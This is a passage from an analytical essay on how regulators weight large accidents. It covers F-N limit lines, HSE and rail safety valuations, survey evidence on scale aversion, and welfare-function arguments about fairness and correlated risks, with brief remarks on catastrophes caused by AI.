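Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, also finds that the score doesn't reflect uncertainty about how often accidents happen, even if analysts report that uncertainty honestly. Suppose one team is sure that an accident has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, while another thinks the frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 500 or zero. The average is the same, so both teams get the same score, whatever the value of γ. Bedford therefore calls the measure disaster averse but risk neutral, and complains that the literature had confused the two. Someone can dislike large accidents without minding uncertainty about their frequency, or the reverse.

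Bedford's remedy is a family of measures with two parameters, one for aversion to disasters and one for aversion to risk, so that doubt about the frequencies can affect the ranking. One simple way to add the extra parameter would be to calculate the score under each possible frequency, square the scores, average them and take the square root. If the team that is sure scores 1 and the doubtful team scores either 0 or 2, the new measure gives the doubtful team about 1.41.

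In this simple version, a regulator can't always score each plant alone and add up the results. Two doubtful plants whose uncertainties are unrelated would together score 2.45, less than the 2.83 their separate scores add up to, because their uncertainties partly cancel. If the doubt about both plants came from the same possible flaw, nothing would cancel, and the pair would score the full 2.83. This drawback seems acceptable, since plants that might share a flaw deserve more worry.

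Returning to limit lines wouldn't remove the uncertainty. If the estimated frequency of the largest accident is too low by a factor of 100, so is the right-hand end of the F-N curve, and the plant may pass when it should fail.

### Limit lines as a way to decide what needs scrutiny

Regulators have usually defended limit lines as an aid to judgment. In 2001 HSE conceded that the F-N method had drawbacks but said that, without much else available, it was a helpful tool "if used sensibly". O'Donnell mentions the worry that F-N curves are poor decision tools because they aren't disutility functions, and cites a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst that considered it, but lists no significant disadvantages for the curves.

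The critique applies more strongly to the line than to the curve. The curve keeps all the frequencies, and O'Donnell notes that it shows whether frequent small accidents or rare large ones contribute most to the expected deaths. In the scheme O'Donnell describes, three lines divide the graph into four bands. A plant's band guides the initial advice on building nearby, and a curve well above the top line would lead to firm advice against it. HSE's withdrawn guidance used societal risk scores to decide how detailed a plant's risk assessment should be and how thoroughly the operator had to justify taking no further safety measures. The scores also affected how far a measure's cost had to exceed its benefit before the operator could refuse it, with one suggestion being a factor of up to ten.

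For this purpose, the information lost by using a neutral line may not matter much. A curve that just touches the line C/n represents at least C expected deaths a year, and at most about 7.5 × C if no accident can kill more than 1,000 people. HSE set the boundary for broadly acceptable risks a hundred times lower than the boundary for the most serious ones. If C belongs to the upper line, a plant that just touches the lower line has at most 0.075 × C expected deaths a year, which is fewer than any plant that reaches the upper line. Similarly, however many just-tolerable plants the regulator pools, their v cannot fall below about 1/7.5. Even if accidents could kill a million people, the factor would grow only from 7.5 to about 14.

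On a line with a slope of 2, expected deaths from just-tolerable plants can differ far more, from 0.001 × C to about 1.6 × C. A scale-averse regulator intends some of that difference, but the line alone doesn't show how much.

The defense is weaker when a limit line alone can rule an option out. Rheinberger and Treich describe a two-step procedure in which regulators discard every option that fails the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of those that remain. Regulators would discard Plant A, whose accident has a frequency of 0.011 a year, before comparing it with Plant B, which is much deadlier. Rheinberger and Treich consider such limits "not well grounded theoretically" and doubt that they can be a sound basis for regulation.

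British companies also use the limits for more than screening. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that HSE's criteria are not in law, but that a chemical site with its own criteria usually has to show they are at least as strict. Companies turn the limit for a whole site into targets for single accident scenarios, and use these to decide how reliable an automatic safety system must be. A poorly set target can leave people underprotected or waste money on unnecessary protection.

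Dividing a limit in this way is the reverse of pooling. Suppose a site has the limit 2/n and two possible accidents, one that kills ten people and one that kills 100. If the company gives each scenario half of the line, it can allow 0.1 of the smaller accidents and 0.01 of the larger ones a year. The test for the whole site would allow 0.18 and 0.02. A limit on expected deaths has no such gap, because the shares always add up to the total.

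HSE also wanted a ceiling on risk. It objected that weighing costs against benefits does not set one, and it believed that some consequences are too extreme to accept however unlikely they are. If a limit applies only to a sum over all accidents, a plant can make up for a more frequent catastrophe by having fewer small accidents, which a limit at each number of deaths prevents. A regulator who wants such a ceiling could keep the F-N line and add a limit on expected deaths to catch plants like Plant B. The regulator would still have to decide in advance what counts as one plant, because an operator free to choose the definition could change the result under either limit.

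## Do people mind one large accident more than many small ones?

Adding up weighted deaths avoids the inconsistencies of a limit line, but someone still has to choose the exponent. Regulators have often looked to public attitudes, as with the Dutch slope of 2, assuming that people mind one large accident more than many small ones and that safety rules should reflect this.

Surveys and experiments give little support to the assumption that people mind one large accident more than many small ones. In the working-paper version of their review, Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen were catastrophe accepting, meaning people tended to prefer the option with the wider range of possible death tolls. Three showed scale aversion, and three were mixed.

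The tally can mislead because the researchers asked very different questions. Some asked people to compare one big crash with several small ones. Others asked whether to gamble with lives in an epidemic, or how to share out scarce medicine. All of these questions fit a definition based on the spread of the death toll, but the ones about accidents are closest to the problem a regulator faces.

### Choosing between large and small accidents

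The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although, according to Rheinberger and Treich's description of the question, reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

London Underground commissioned a more careful study after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. In 1994 the researchers questioned 30 focus groups of passengers. One question was whether passengers agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the 222 people who answered, 20% agreed, 13% were neutral and 67% disagreed.

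The 67% who disagreed may include people who thought the two equally bad, so their answer doesn't show that they thought the separate accidents worse, as Rheinberger and Treich take it to. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports in full a second question that separates the two views. Respondents were asked whether London Underground should spend a fixed sum on preventing 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years in large accidents or in small ones. Of those asked, 46% preferred to prevent the small accidents, 23% preferred to prevent the large ones, and 31% thought the two schemes equally good. So neither scale aversion nor the opposite preference had a majority.

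The researchers then asked anyone with a preference how far the numbers would have to change before the two schemes seemed equal. On average, people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident, which is almost neutral. But the original report, *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995), found that people would pay more for safety on the Underground than on the roads. It attributed the whole premium to control, voluntariness and responsibility rather than to the possibility of a large accident.

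Some of the passengers answered as they did because they doubted that money spent on preventing large accidents would achieve much, since each such accident has its own unpredictable cause. They were told to assume that both schemes would prevent the same number of deaths, but they seem not to have believed it. To that extent, their answers reflect what they thought would work rather than how bad they think a large accident is.

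Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues ran a similar survey on traffic safety in Sweden in 2012, with death tolls of up to 200. Members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. Among public administrators, about 40% gave priority to the large accidents, about 40% to the small ones, and the rest had no preference.

### An exponent below 1

A few researchers have measured the preference precisely enough to estimate the aversion exponent. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts two tasks involving between one and 100 deaths, and found that neither group was scale averse. In one task, participants compared pairs of gambles and adjusted a number until the two seemed equally bad. Each answer became the starting point for the next comparison, so the sequence showed how quickly perceived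 harm grew with the number of deaths. Most people's answers implied an exponent below 1. An earlier study by Abrahamsson and Johansson used the same method and also found exponents below 1 for most people.

In the other task, people chose between road safety options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died in them. The estimated exponent was 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts as much as about 4.5 accidents that kill one person each. If the same exponent held for larger accidents, one that kills 100 people would count as much as about 48 single-death accidents, compared with 631 under HSE's exponent of 1.4.

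There is no good reason to think that the estimate holds for larger accidents. The road safety task covered one to six deaths a year, and a power law that fits those numbers could fail badly at 1,000 deaths. The estimate is better evidence that the exponent is not steep for ordinary road accidents than that it is shallow for all accidents.

### British railways drop their premium

Britain's railways once paid extra to prevent large accidents, but stopped after researchers asked the public. In 1994 British Rail adopted two money values for preventing a death. The lower value was £715,330, the same as for roads, and applied where people had considerable control, such as in platform accidents that kill one person. The higher value was £2 million, 2.8 times as much, and applied to risks that affected many people at once, that people could do little about, or that were already high. The higher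 value was based on the judgment of people with long experience of such decisions, who considered the potential for catastrophe along with dread, blame and lack of control.

The public took a different view. In a 1998 study with 130 people, only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents justified putting rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, and HSE commissioned a follow-up with 150 people from the London commuter area. The share rose only to 23%. The value people placed on rail safety relative to road safety rose more, from 0.83 to about 1, so the crash seems to have made people more worried about trains without making many of them scale averse. The comparison isn't perfect, since people in the second sample lived closer to the crash and the researchers ensured that at least 40% were regular rail users.

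The Rail Safety and Standards Board gave up the higher value in 2003. It then commissioned two larger surveys, which took place in 2006, one with 1,033 people in their homes and one with 1,957 people online. Each person chose between two programs that would each prevent ten deaths over ten years, and the researchers adjusted the numbers until the programs seemed equally good. Jones-Lee and Spackman give the pooled results, with the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident set at 1:

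| Who dies, and how | Relative value of preventing the death |
|---|---|
| Adult passenger in a large collision after a signal failure | 1.18 |
| Adult passenger in a large accident with a fire in a tunnel | 1.11 |
| Responsible adult passenger who trips and falls from a platform | 0.86 |
| Adult trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.41 |
| Drunk adult passenger who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, conclude that people did not value preventing a death in a large accident significantly more than preventing a single death. Whether the victims were to blame made far more difference. People would let two or three trespassers or drunk passengers die to save one passenger who had behaved responsibly.

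Philip Thomas, an engineer at City University London, objected to the statistic behind these figures, according to *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* (2014), a news release about the work. The researchers gave each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction. If someone valued a death in a large accident at four times a single death, the large accident scored 1 and the single death 0.25. They then averaged the scores for each option and divided one average by the other.

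Suppose one person is neutral and another thinks a death in a large accident matters 100 times as much as a single death. The large accident scores 1 for both. The single death scores 1 for the first person and 0.01 for the second, an average of 0.505, so the index is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. It would still be below 2 if the second person had said a million. Thomas thinks this discriminates against people who want much more spent on large accidents, and would take the plain average of the two ratios, 1 and 100, which is 50.5.

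The plain average is also flawed, because its result depends on which way the ratios are written. If one person gives large accidents twice the weight of small ones and another gives them half, their views balance and the index is 1. The average of the two ratios, however, is 1.25, which suggests a premium for large accidents. If the researchers had divided small by large instead, the average would still be 1.25 but would suggest a premium for small accidents.

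Thomas's objection matters more for some of the surveys than for others. The Underground figure of 0.98 is a plain average, and the index lowers it to 0.79, so neither method shows a premium. For the 2006 surveys, the plain average of the same answers would be at least as high as the index and might be much higher. The figures of 1.18 and 1.11 could therefore understate the extra weight a minority wanted to give large accidents, though they remain a fair guide to what most people wanted.

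Jones-Lee and Spackman have doubts about online surveys. In a 2007 survey, more than a fifth of the 1,098 people who compared two injuries rated the one that needed no hospital visit as worse than the one that needed a night in hospital. The 2006 results are more reliable because interviews in people's homes produced nearly the same answers as the online survey.

### The three results that show scale aversion

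Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked 118 people to choose between two options for a group of 100. In the first, society sacrifices one anonymous person and the other 99 survive. The second is a gamble in which each of the 100 runs a separate 1 in 100 risk of dying. Both have one expected death, but the gamble has about a 26% chance of two or more deaths and a 37% chance of none. Of the 118 people, 100 chose the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble, so the original result is weak evidence. Neither option includes a large accident anyway, because the risks in the gamble are independent.

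The second study comes closer to the regulator's question. Hubert and colleagues (1991) interviewed 22 senior French public administrators. They asked each one what probability of an accident with 100 deaths, and then with 1,000, would be as bad as a 10% chance of an accident with ten. That 10% chance amounts to one expected death, so someone neutral about scale would answer 1% and 0.1%. Someone with an exponent of 2 would answer 0.1% and 0.001%. The officials were strongly scale averse. Rheinberger and Treich warn that they were responsible for local safety and may have been considering other constraints.

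Itaoka and colleagues (2006) studied how much people would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity from fossil fuels and nuclear power. The nuclear options varied both the probability of a catastrophic accident and the number of people it would kill, between 4,000 and 20,000. People's choices depended on the number of deaths if the accident happened, but hardly on its probability. Rheinberger and Treich count this as scale aversion. The result could also mean that people found the probabilities hard to understand or didn't believe them.

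Like the French administrators, the experienced decision makers whose judgments lay behind British Rail's premium leaned toward aversion. The Swedish administrators were evenly split, but the Swedish public gave priority to small accidents. Officials may be more averse than the public because they have to answer for a disaster in a way that the public does not. The hazard experts in Rheinberger's experiments did not fit this pattern, and 22 people in France are too few to settle the question. But if officials really are more averse, steep limit lines may reflect the attitudes of the people who draw them more than those of the public.

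### Why do the answers differ?

Wording alone can reverse the result. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain program, but only 22% chose it when the same outcomes were described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under that program. In Druckman (2001), 68% chose the certain program with the lives-saved wording, 23% with the deaths wording, and 43% when the question gave both numbers.

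People accept the risk of a catastrophe when the question is worded in terms of deaths, which is also what regulators' F-N curves count. Baruch Fischhoff thought this was also the natural way to word such questions. In experiments that varied the death toll between 100 and 100,000, at least 70% of his subjects chose the gamble every time.

That preference for gambles may have little to do with size. People dislike condemning someone to certain death, and a gamble leaves everyone a chance. An experiment by Keller and Sarin shows how strong this concern is. In their scenario, a disease threatens 100 islanders, half in the north and half in the south, and there isn't enough serum to protect them all. A health officer can give everyone a small dose, so that each has a 10% risk of death, or give all the serum to the northerners, who then have a 5% risk while the southerners have 15%. Expected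 deaths are ten either way. All but one of the 53 subjects shared the serum equally, and when asked which option was fairer, they gave answers that almost perfectly matched their choices.

Rheinberger and Treich count this among the 13 catastrophe-accepting results because sharing the serum makes the death toll slightly more variable. The standard deviation is 3.00 deaths if everyone gets the same dose and 2.96 if the northerners get all the serum. It is hard to believe that anyone chose on the basis of so small a difference, and the result would look much the same if the fairer split had also made the death toll less variable. A regulator concerned with chemical plant explosions can therefore safely ignore it.

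Another explanation is that people lose sensitivity as numbers grow. Psychologists have long known that the brighter a light already is, the more it must brighten before anyone notices. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people were, similarly, largely insensitive to the number of lives saved when many more were at risk. If feelings work this way, an accident with 1,000 deaths will seem less than ten times as bad as one with 100, which is what an exponent below 1 describes. Many people would presumably disown this reaction if someone pointed it out to them. Surveys can't settle whether regulators should follow it anyway, because that is an ethical question.

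Dread, by contrast, makes people more scale averse. Rheinberger and Treich use it to explain why Itaoka and colleagues found scale aversion about nuclear power while Rheinberger found the opposite about roads. A nuclear accident is rare and people living nearby can do little about it, but drivers feel that they have some control. This is plausible, but the nuclear accidents in these studies killed thousands of people and the road accidents killed at most six, so the size of the accidents could explain the difference just as well. Researchers would have to ask people about small nuclear accidents or enormous road accidents to separate the two explanations.

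People also judge a death toll by comparison with others they have seen. Olivola and Sagara (2009) changed subjects' answers to the disease problem by first showing them different sets of death tolls. Responsibility seems to matter too, as some of Rheinberger's subjects said afterwards that they would hold the authorities to account for a series of small accidents but would attribute a rare large one to chance.

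Slovic and colleagues concluded in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no formula based only on the number of deaths could capture how society reacts, partly because an accident can be a signal of future trouble. A minor failure at a new kind of plant may alarm people more than a bus crash that kills 30, because it suggests that nobody understands the plant. If so, people can be deeply upset by a particular disaster without being scale averse, and a regulator would be wrong to take the outcry as proof that they are.

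### Real money, and much larger death tolls

All of these questions about deaths are necessarily hypothetical. Respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and few people have ever allocated a safety budget. In most of the questions, respondents were also told to ignore costs.

Experiments with money can use real stakes. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, gave 91 people, mostly students in Rome, €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it. One version used a separate draw for each person, and the other used a single draw for everyone. People would pay an average of €2.21 to remove the separate risk and €1.92 to remove the shared one, even though each person's odds were the same. The same people would give up less of an imaginary fortune to eliminate the risk of nuclear war than that of a fatal illness, but those risks differ in so many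 other ways that the comparison shows little.

An earlier insurance experiment by Friedl and colleagues (2014) also found that people would pay more to insure against losses that strike people separately than against losses that strike everyone at once. Perhaps a loss hurts less when everyone else has it too. But the participants were protecting their own money, and someone who dislikes being the only one to lose money might still think it worse for a whole town to die together than for the same number of people to die in separate accidents.

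A more serious limitation is that most of the studies dealt with fewer than 1,000 deaths, while the debate about AI includes accidents that could kill millions. In Rheinberger and Treich's table, only the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) considers accidents that large, with death tolls of up to 200 million. Rheinberger and Treich class his result as catastrophe accepting. Sunstein describes three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and the certainty of 200 deaths. He would deal with the first problem first, but feared that many people would put it last because they neglect very unlikely harms. People who put it last for that reason would be ignoring the risk, so their ranking wouldn't show that they find 200 million deaths acceptable.

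In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two. Anyone who simply counts deaths would agree, because the first difference is 80% of humanity and the second is 20%. An aversion exponent would have to be above about 3.1 to make the second difference greater, so the answers rule out only extreme scale aversion. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, which suggests that many had been counting only the people alive at the time.

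None of these studies asked about AI accidents. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably resemble Itaoka's nuclear accidents more than a road crash, since it would be unfamiliar and beyond most people's control, so people might be more averse to it than the tally of 19 results suggests. In the rail surveys, blame affected people's answers much more than scale did, and blame would also differ between centralized and diffuse AI. A single developer would be an obvious culprit for one huge accident, while thousands of small accidents might have thousands of different culprits, including some of the victims. A public survey comparing centralized and diffuse AI would therefore have to hold blame constant to measure the effect of scale.

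## Are there good reasons to weight large accidents more heavily?

Surveys show little support for scale aversion, but most people could be wrong about how bad a large accident is. A regulator might still have a good reason to treat one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each. That reason would have to be strong enough to overturn the simplest view, that every death counts the same.

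Standard cost-benefit analysis gives large accidents no extra weight. Analysts multiply the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Rheinberger and Treich give the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure as about $8 million. At that value, removing a hazard with 200 expected deaths is worth $1.6 billion, whether the hazard is sure to kill 200 people or has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million.

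Weighting all deaths equally prevents as many deaths as the budget allows, and extra weight for large accidents can only lower that number. With HSE's exponent of 1.4, a regulator would rather prevent one accident with 100 deaths than 600 accidents with one death each. If both options cost the same, that choice would lead to 500 more deaths. Anyone who defends it has to explain why the large accident is so much worse.

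### The harm that a large accident does to survivors

One explanation is that deaths can do more damage to everyone else when they happen together. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a remote village whose only two doctors, Ann and Bob, are in danger. The choice is between exactly one of them dying and an even chance that both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but the village would struggle to attract new doctors, so losing both would be far more than twice as bad as losing one.

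The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for a steep limit line are of this kind, since overwhelmed emergency services and a shattered neighborhood both harm people who survived the accident itself. Sunstein applies the argument to an extreme case. He puts a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths ahead of 200 certain deaths because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. That seems right, because a country's farms, hospitals and courts carry on as before after 200 deaths, but after 200 million there might be too few people left to run them, and many of the survivors would die too.

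Sunstein therefore favors a cost-benefit analysis that gives catastrophic losses extra weight, but the right amount is much harder to determine. With an exponent of 1.4, one loss of 200 million people is about 250 times as bad as a million separate losses of 200 people each. With an exponent of 2, it is a million times as bad.

Large accidents also destroy property, and the case for giving these losses extra weight depends on insurance. Suppose each of a million households has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing a house worth €200,000. If the houses burn down separately, about 1,000 burn each year, and an insurer can cover everyone by charging each household little more than €200 a year. If a flood destroys all of them together once in 1,000 years, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer has to pay €200 billion at once.

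Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, lists this concentration of losses among the obstacles to insuring the Netherlands against large floods. Without full insurance at a fair price, bearing a risk usually costs more than the expected loss, because most people would pay more than that to be rid of the risk. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only the expected loss will therefore favor flood defenses that are too weak. Jongejan proposes an insurance scheme led by the national government. If it worked, it would remove much of this reason for giving large accidents extra weight.

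### Why not count these harms directly?

An analyst can add all of these harms to the total as consequences, without an aversion factor. If losing both doctors would lead to ten more deaths in the village, the option that might kill both has six expected deaths, and the other has one. An analyst who counts every death equally would already choose the safer option.

Adding an aversion factor as well can count the same harm twice. Suppose a town's hospitals can treat 100 badly injured people at once, and that 10% of treated patients die, compared with 50% of untreated ones. An explosion that badly injures 100 people kills 10, while one that badly injures 1,000 kills 460 (10 of the 100 treated and 450 of the 900 untreated). The overwhelmed hospitals make the larger explosion much deadlier, but a competent analyst will already have plotted it at 460 deaths on the F-N curve. If the analyst then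 raises 460 to the power of 1.4, they count the effect of the overwhelmed hospitals again.

Stefánsson thinks that defining catastrophe by "fatalities" is plausible only if the word also covers indirect effects, perhaps even the total loss of welfare. If the total already includes every effect, it is unclear what an aversion factor would add. It is hard to see why it would be worse for a thousand hermits, who know nobody and do no work that anyone relies on, to die on one day than on a thousand different days. Someone who thinks it would be worse may have in mind the loss of a way of life, but an analyst could count that too.

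Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, catastrophes matter only through how bad and how likely they are. A regulator can still use an exponent above 1, but only by claiming that the hundredth death in an accident does more harm than the first. A separate rule for outcomes worse than some threshold is harder to defend. Martin Peterson proved that this kind of aversion to catastrophe violates principles even weaker than those of expected utility theory.

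Analysts often can't estimate the indirect effects. Nobody has good data on how a country would fare after losing two-thirds of its people, and any effect that analysts leave out counts as zero. Using a rough aversion factor might then be more accurate than using none.

But raising the death toll to a power is a poor way to account for indirect harm. It adds weight from the second death onward, although a second death wouldn't overwhelm a hospital. It also ignores what the deaths have in common. Rheinberger and Treich leave open whether deaths that come "together" share a cause, a place, a time or a social group, and different harms depend on different shared features. A contaminated medicine that kills 100 people in 100 towns over a year has a single cause but doesn't overwhelm any hospital.

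Some indirect effects make it better for people to die together, so Schelling wanted the family of four to share one aircraft, leaving none of them to mourn. An exponent of 1.4 instead favors separate flights, which kill exactly one of them and score 1, over a shared flight, which has a one in four chance of killing all four and scores 1.74. The doctors should take separate planes because their patients would suffer most if both doctors died, but the family should fly together because its members would suffer most if only one of them died.

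Public reactions to real accidents don't follow the death toll closely either. Austria held two days of national mourning after a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people. In 2010, 552 people died on the country's roads, and Stefánsson notes that few would call that a catastrophe. The contrast supports what Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, that no formula based only on the death toll is adequate.

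Their conclusion counts against an exponent of 1 as much as an exponent of 2, at least as a prediction of how society will react. It doesn't show that some deaths matter more than others. If an accident signals future trouble, as they argued, the regulator should raise the estimated frequency of accidents at similar plants rather than give more weight to the deaths.

### Fairer risks can mean a wider spread of deaths

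Extra weight for large accidents can also conflict with fairness. *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, considers a regulator who wants to share risk evenly, other things being equal. Take Ann and Bob again, but without the village. In the first arrangement, Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. In the second, each has an independent one in two risk of death.

| | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies | Expected deaths |
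|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann certain to die, Bob safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each has an independent one-half risk | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

The second arrangement is fairer, but it makes the number of deaths uncertain, with a one in four chance that both die. A regulator who counts only expected deaths has no preference. With an exponent of 1.4, the first arrangement scores 1 and the second about 1.16, so a scale-averse regulator would choose the first and let Ann die.

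The same thing happens with less extreme risks. When two people's risks are independent, the chance that both die is the product of their risks, which for a fixed total is largest when the risks are equal. Risks of 0.8 and 0.2 give a 16% chance that both die, 0.6 and 0.4 give 24%, and 0.5 each gives 25%. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, so expected deaths don't change. Keeney showed that any score based only on the number of deaths must be catastrophe accepting to always favor the fairer arrangement, which means an exponent below 1 on the aversion scale.

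*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) reports the experiment about sacrificing one person in 100, which Hammerton and colleagues designed to test this argument. A later replication contradicted their result.

The conflict is tiny in large populations as long as the risks are independent. Suppose a hazard is expected to kill 1,000 of a million people. If the victims are fixed in advance, the death toll is exactly 1,000. If everyone has an independent 1 in 1,000 risk, the toll will usually fall between about 940 and 1,060. Even with an exponent of 2, sharing the risk equally raises the score by only 0.1%, and hardly any regulator would give up that much fairness to avoid so small an increase.

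Regulators can also give fairness its own weight. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Robert Winkler separated the fairness of the risks people face from the fairness of who dies, and combined both with the number of deaths in one model. A regulator who uses such a model still has to trade these aims off, but can see how much of one they are giving up for another.

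### Diamond's three situations

The economist Peter Diamond devised an example in 1967 that separates the different kinds of fairness from scale. A coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob live or die:

| Situation | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both live | Both die |
| B | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann dies, Bob lives |
| C | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann lives, Bob dies |

The expected number of deaths is one in every situation. The number of deaths varies most in A, but Ann and Bob either both live or both die. In B, they have equal chances of survival, but only one of them survives. In C, Bob is certain to die.

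Economists compare such situations with social welfare functions, which combine everyone's prospects into one score. Rheinberger and Treich apply several to Diamond's example, giving each person a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying. The utilitarian function adds up expected utilities. Prioritarian functions give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for instance by taking the square root of each person's utility before adding. An ex ante version applies this weighting to people's expected utilities before the coin lands, while an ex post version applies it to their utilities in each outcome and then averages over heads and tails.

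Two other functions are sensitive to scale. Marc Fleurbaey's asks what level of utility, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual outcome. With square roots, one survivor and one death are as good as a utility of 0.25 for each person. Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber's function for two people is

(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)]

where u₁ and u₂ are the two utilities and ε sets the attitude to scale. With ε at 0.5, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth only 1.5, so the loss of the last survivor matters more than the loss of the first.

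| Welfare function | A | B | C | Attitude to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | Neutral |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Fleurbaey | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Accepting |
| Bommier and Zuber (ε = 0.5) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Averse |

With a negative ε, Bommier and Zuber's function would become accepting of catastrophe. Fleurbaey's function ranks A higher because it treats unequal fates as bad, and fates are equal when everyone lives or everyone dies. This is the preference for a common fate that Schelling recommended to the family. Concern about inequality can make someone less averse to catastrophe. Both scale-sensitive functions rank B and C equally, so they treat tossing a coin as no better or worse than simply choosing Bob.

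Another drawback of sensitivity to scale is that the value of helping one person depends on what happens to people whom the decision can't affect. Economists call this non-separability. Suppose a rescue crew can reach only one of two sinking boats and save one person. The first boat carries one person, and the second carries 100, of whom 99 will drown whatever the crew does. With an exponent of 1.4, the rescue from the second boat counts almost nine times as much as the rescue from the first. The person on the first boat could fairly object that the crew saves one life either way.

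A scale-averse regulator may even reject a change that makes everyone safer. Suppose Ann and Bob are in situation B, where each has a 50% risk of death. A new arrangement would give them a 49% chance of dying together and a 51% chance of both surviving. If they cared only about their own survival, both would prefer it, but with an exponent of 1.4 the score rises from 1 to about 1.29, so the regulator rejects it. This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer an option if everyone in it does. The regulator could reply that Ann and Bob each consider only their own odds, while others would suffer if both died. That is a good reply if Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a village, but not if nobody else would suffer from their deaths.

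Situation B also shows a way to avoid Keeney's conflict, because it is as fair as giving Ann and Bob independent risks of one in two but never kills both. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012), by Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey, finds that when two people face independent risks and only life or death is at stake, there are more ways to respect both fair chances and good outcomes than in general.

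### When people's risks are linked

Keeney's theorem assumes that risks are independent, which is rarely true of the accidents that worry regulators. When a chemical tank explodes, people nearby tend to die together. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extended the theorem to linked risks in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017) and found that the conflict can disappear.

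In their main example, one person starts with a risk of one half and the other with a risk of one quarter, and the two risks are independent. The regulator then equalizes the risks at three eighths each. Expected deaths stay at 0.75, but the spread depends on how the new risks are linked:

| | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, independent | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
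| Equal, independent | 14.1% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Equal, never die together | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Equal, always die together | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

When the equal risks are independent, the spread is slightly wider than before, as Keeney said. But if the two people never die together, the fairer arrangement also has a narrower spread. For two people, the spread widens exactly when the chance that both die goes up. Here, that happens if the correlation between the new risks is above about −0.07, so even a slight tendency for one person to survive when the other dies removes the conflict.

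Some starting points allow no such improvement. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, the death toll is already fixed at one. Equalizing their risks can at best keep it fixed at one, as Diamond's coin toss does.

With more than two people, the correlation between each pair of risks no longer settles which arrangement is more catastrophic. In another example from Bernard and colleagues, three people have risks of three quarters, one half and one quarter, and a change gives each of them a risk of one half. No two of the risks are correlated before or after. Before the change, all three die with a probability of one in eight. Afterwards, exactly two die with a probability of three quarters, and otherwise nobody does. The fairer arrangement scores slightly worse with an exponent of 2 (3 against 2.875) but better with an exponent of 3 (6 against 6.375). Two regulators who both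 dislike large accidents could therefore disagree about which arrangement is more catastrophic.

A new technology can change both fairness and correlation. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which would equalize drivers' risks by making up for differences in skill. But a bug in its software could crash every car on the same day. Deaths would be more bunched mainly because all the drivers depended on the same software, and giving them different systems of similar quality would reduce the bunching without making anyone's risk less fair.

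This makes Keeney's theorem a weak objection to scale aversion in most practical cases. Regulators usually worry about correlated deaths, and they can often reduce the correlation without changing each person's risk. For example, if 100 workers move from one building into ten separate ones, the largest possible explosion kills fewer of them, even if each worker's chance of dying stays the same.

### What would justify an exponent above 1?

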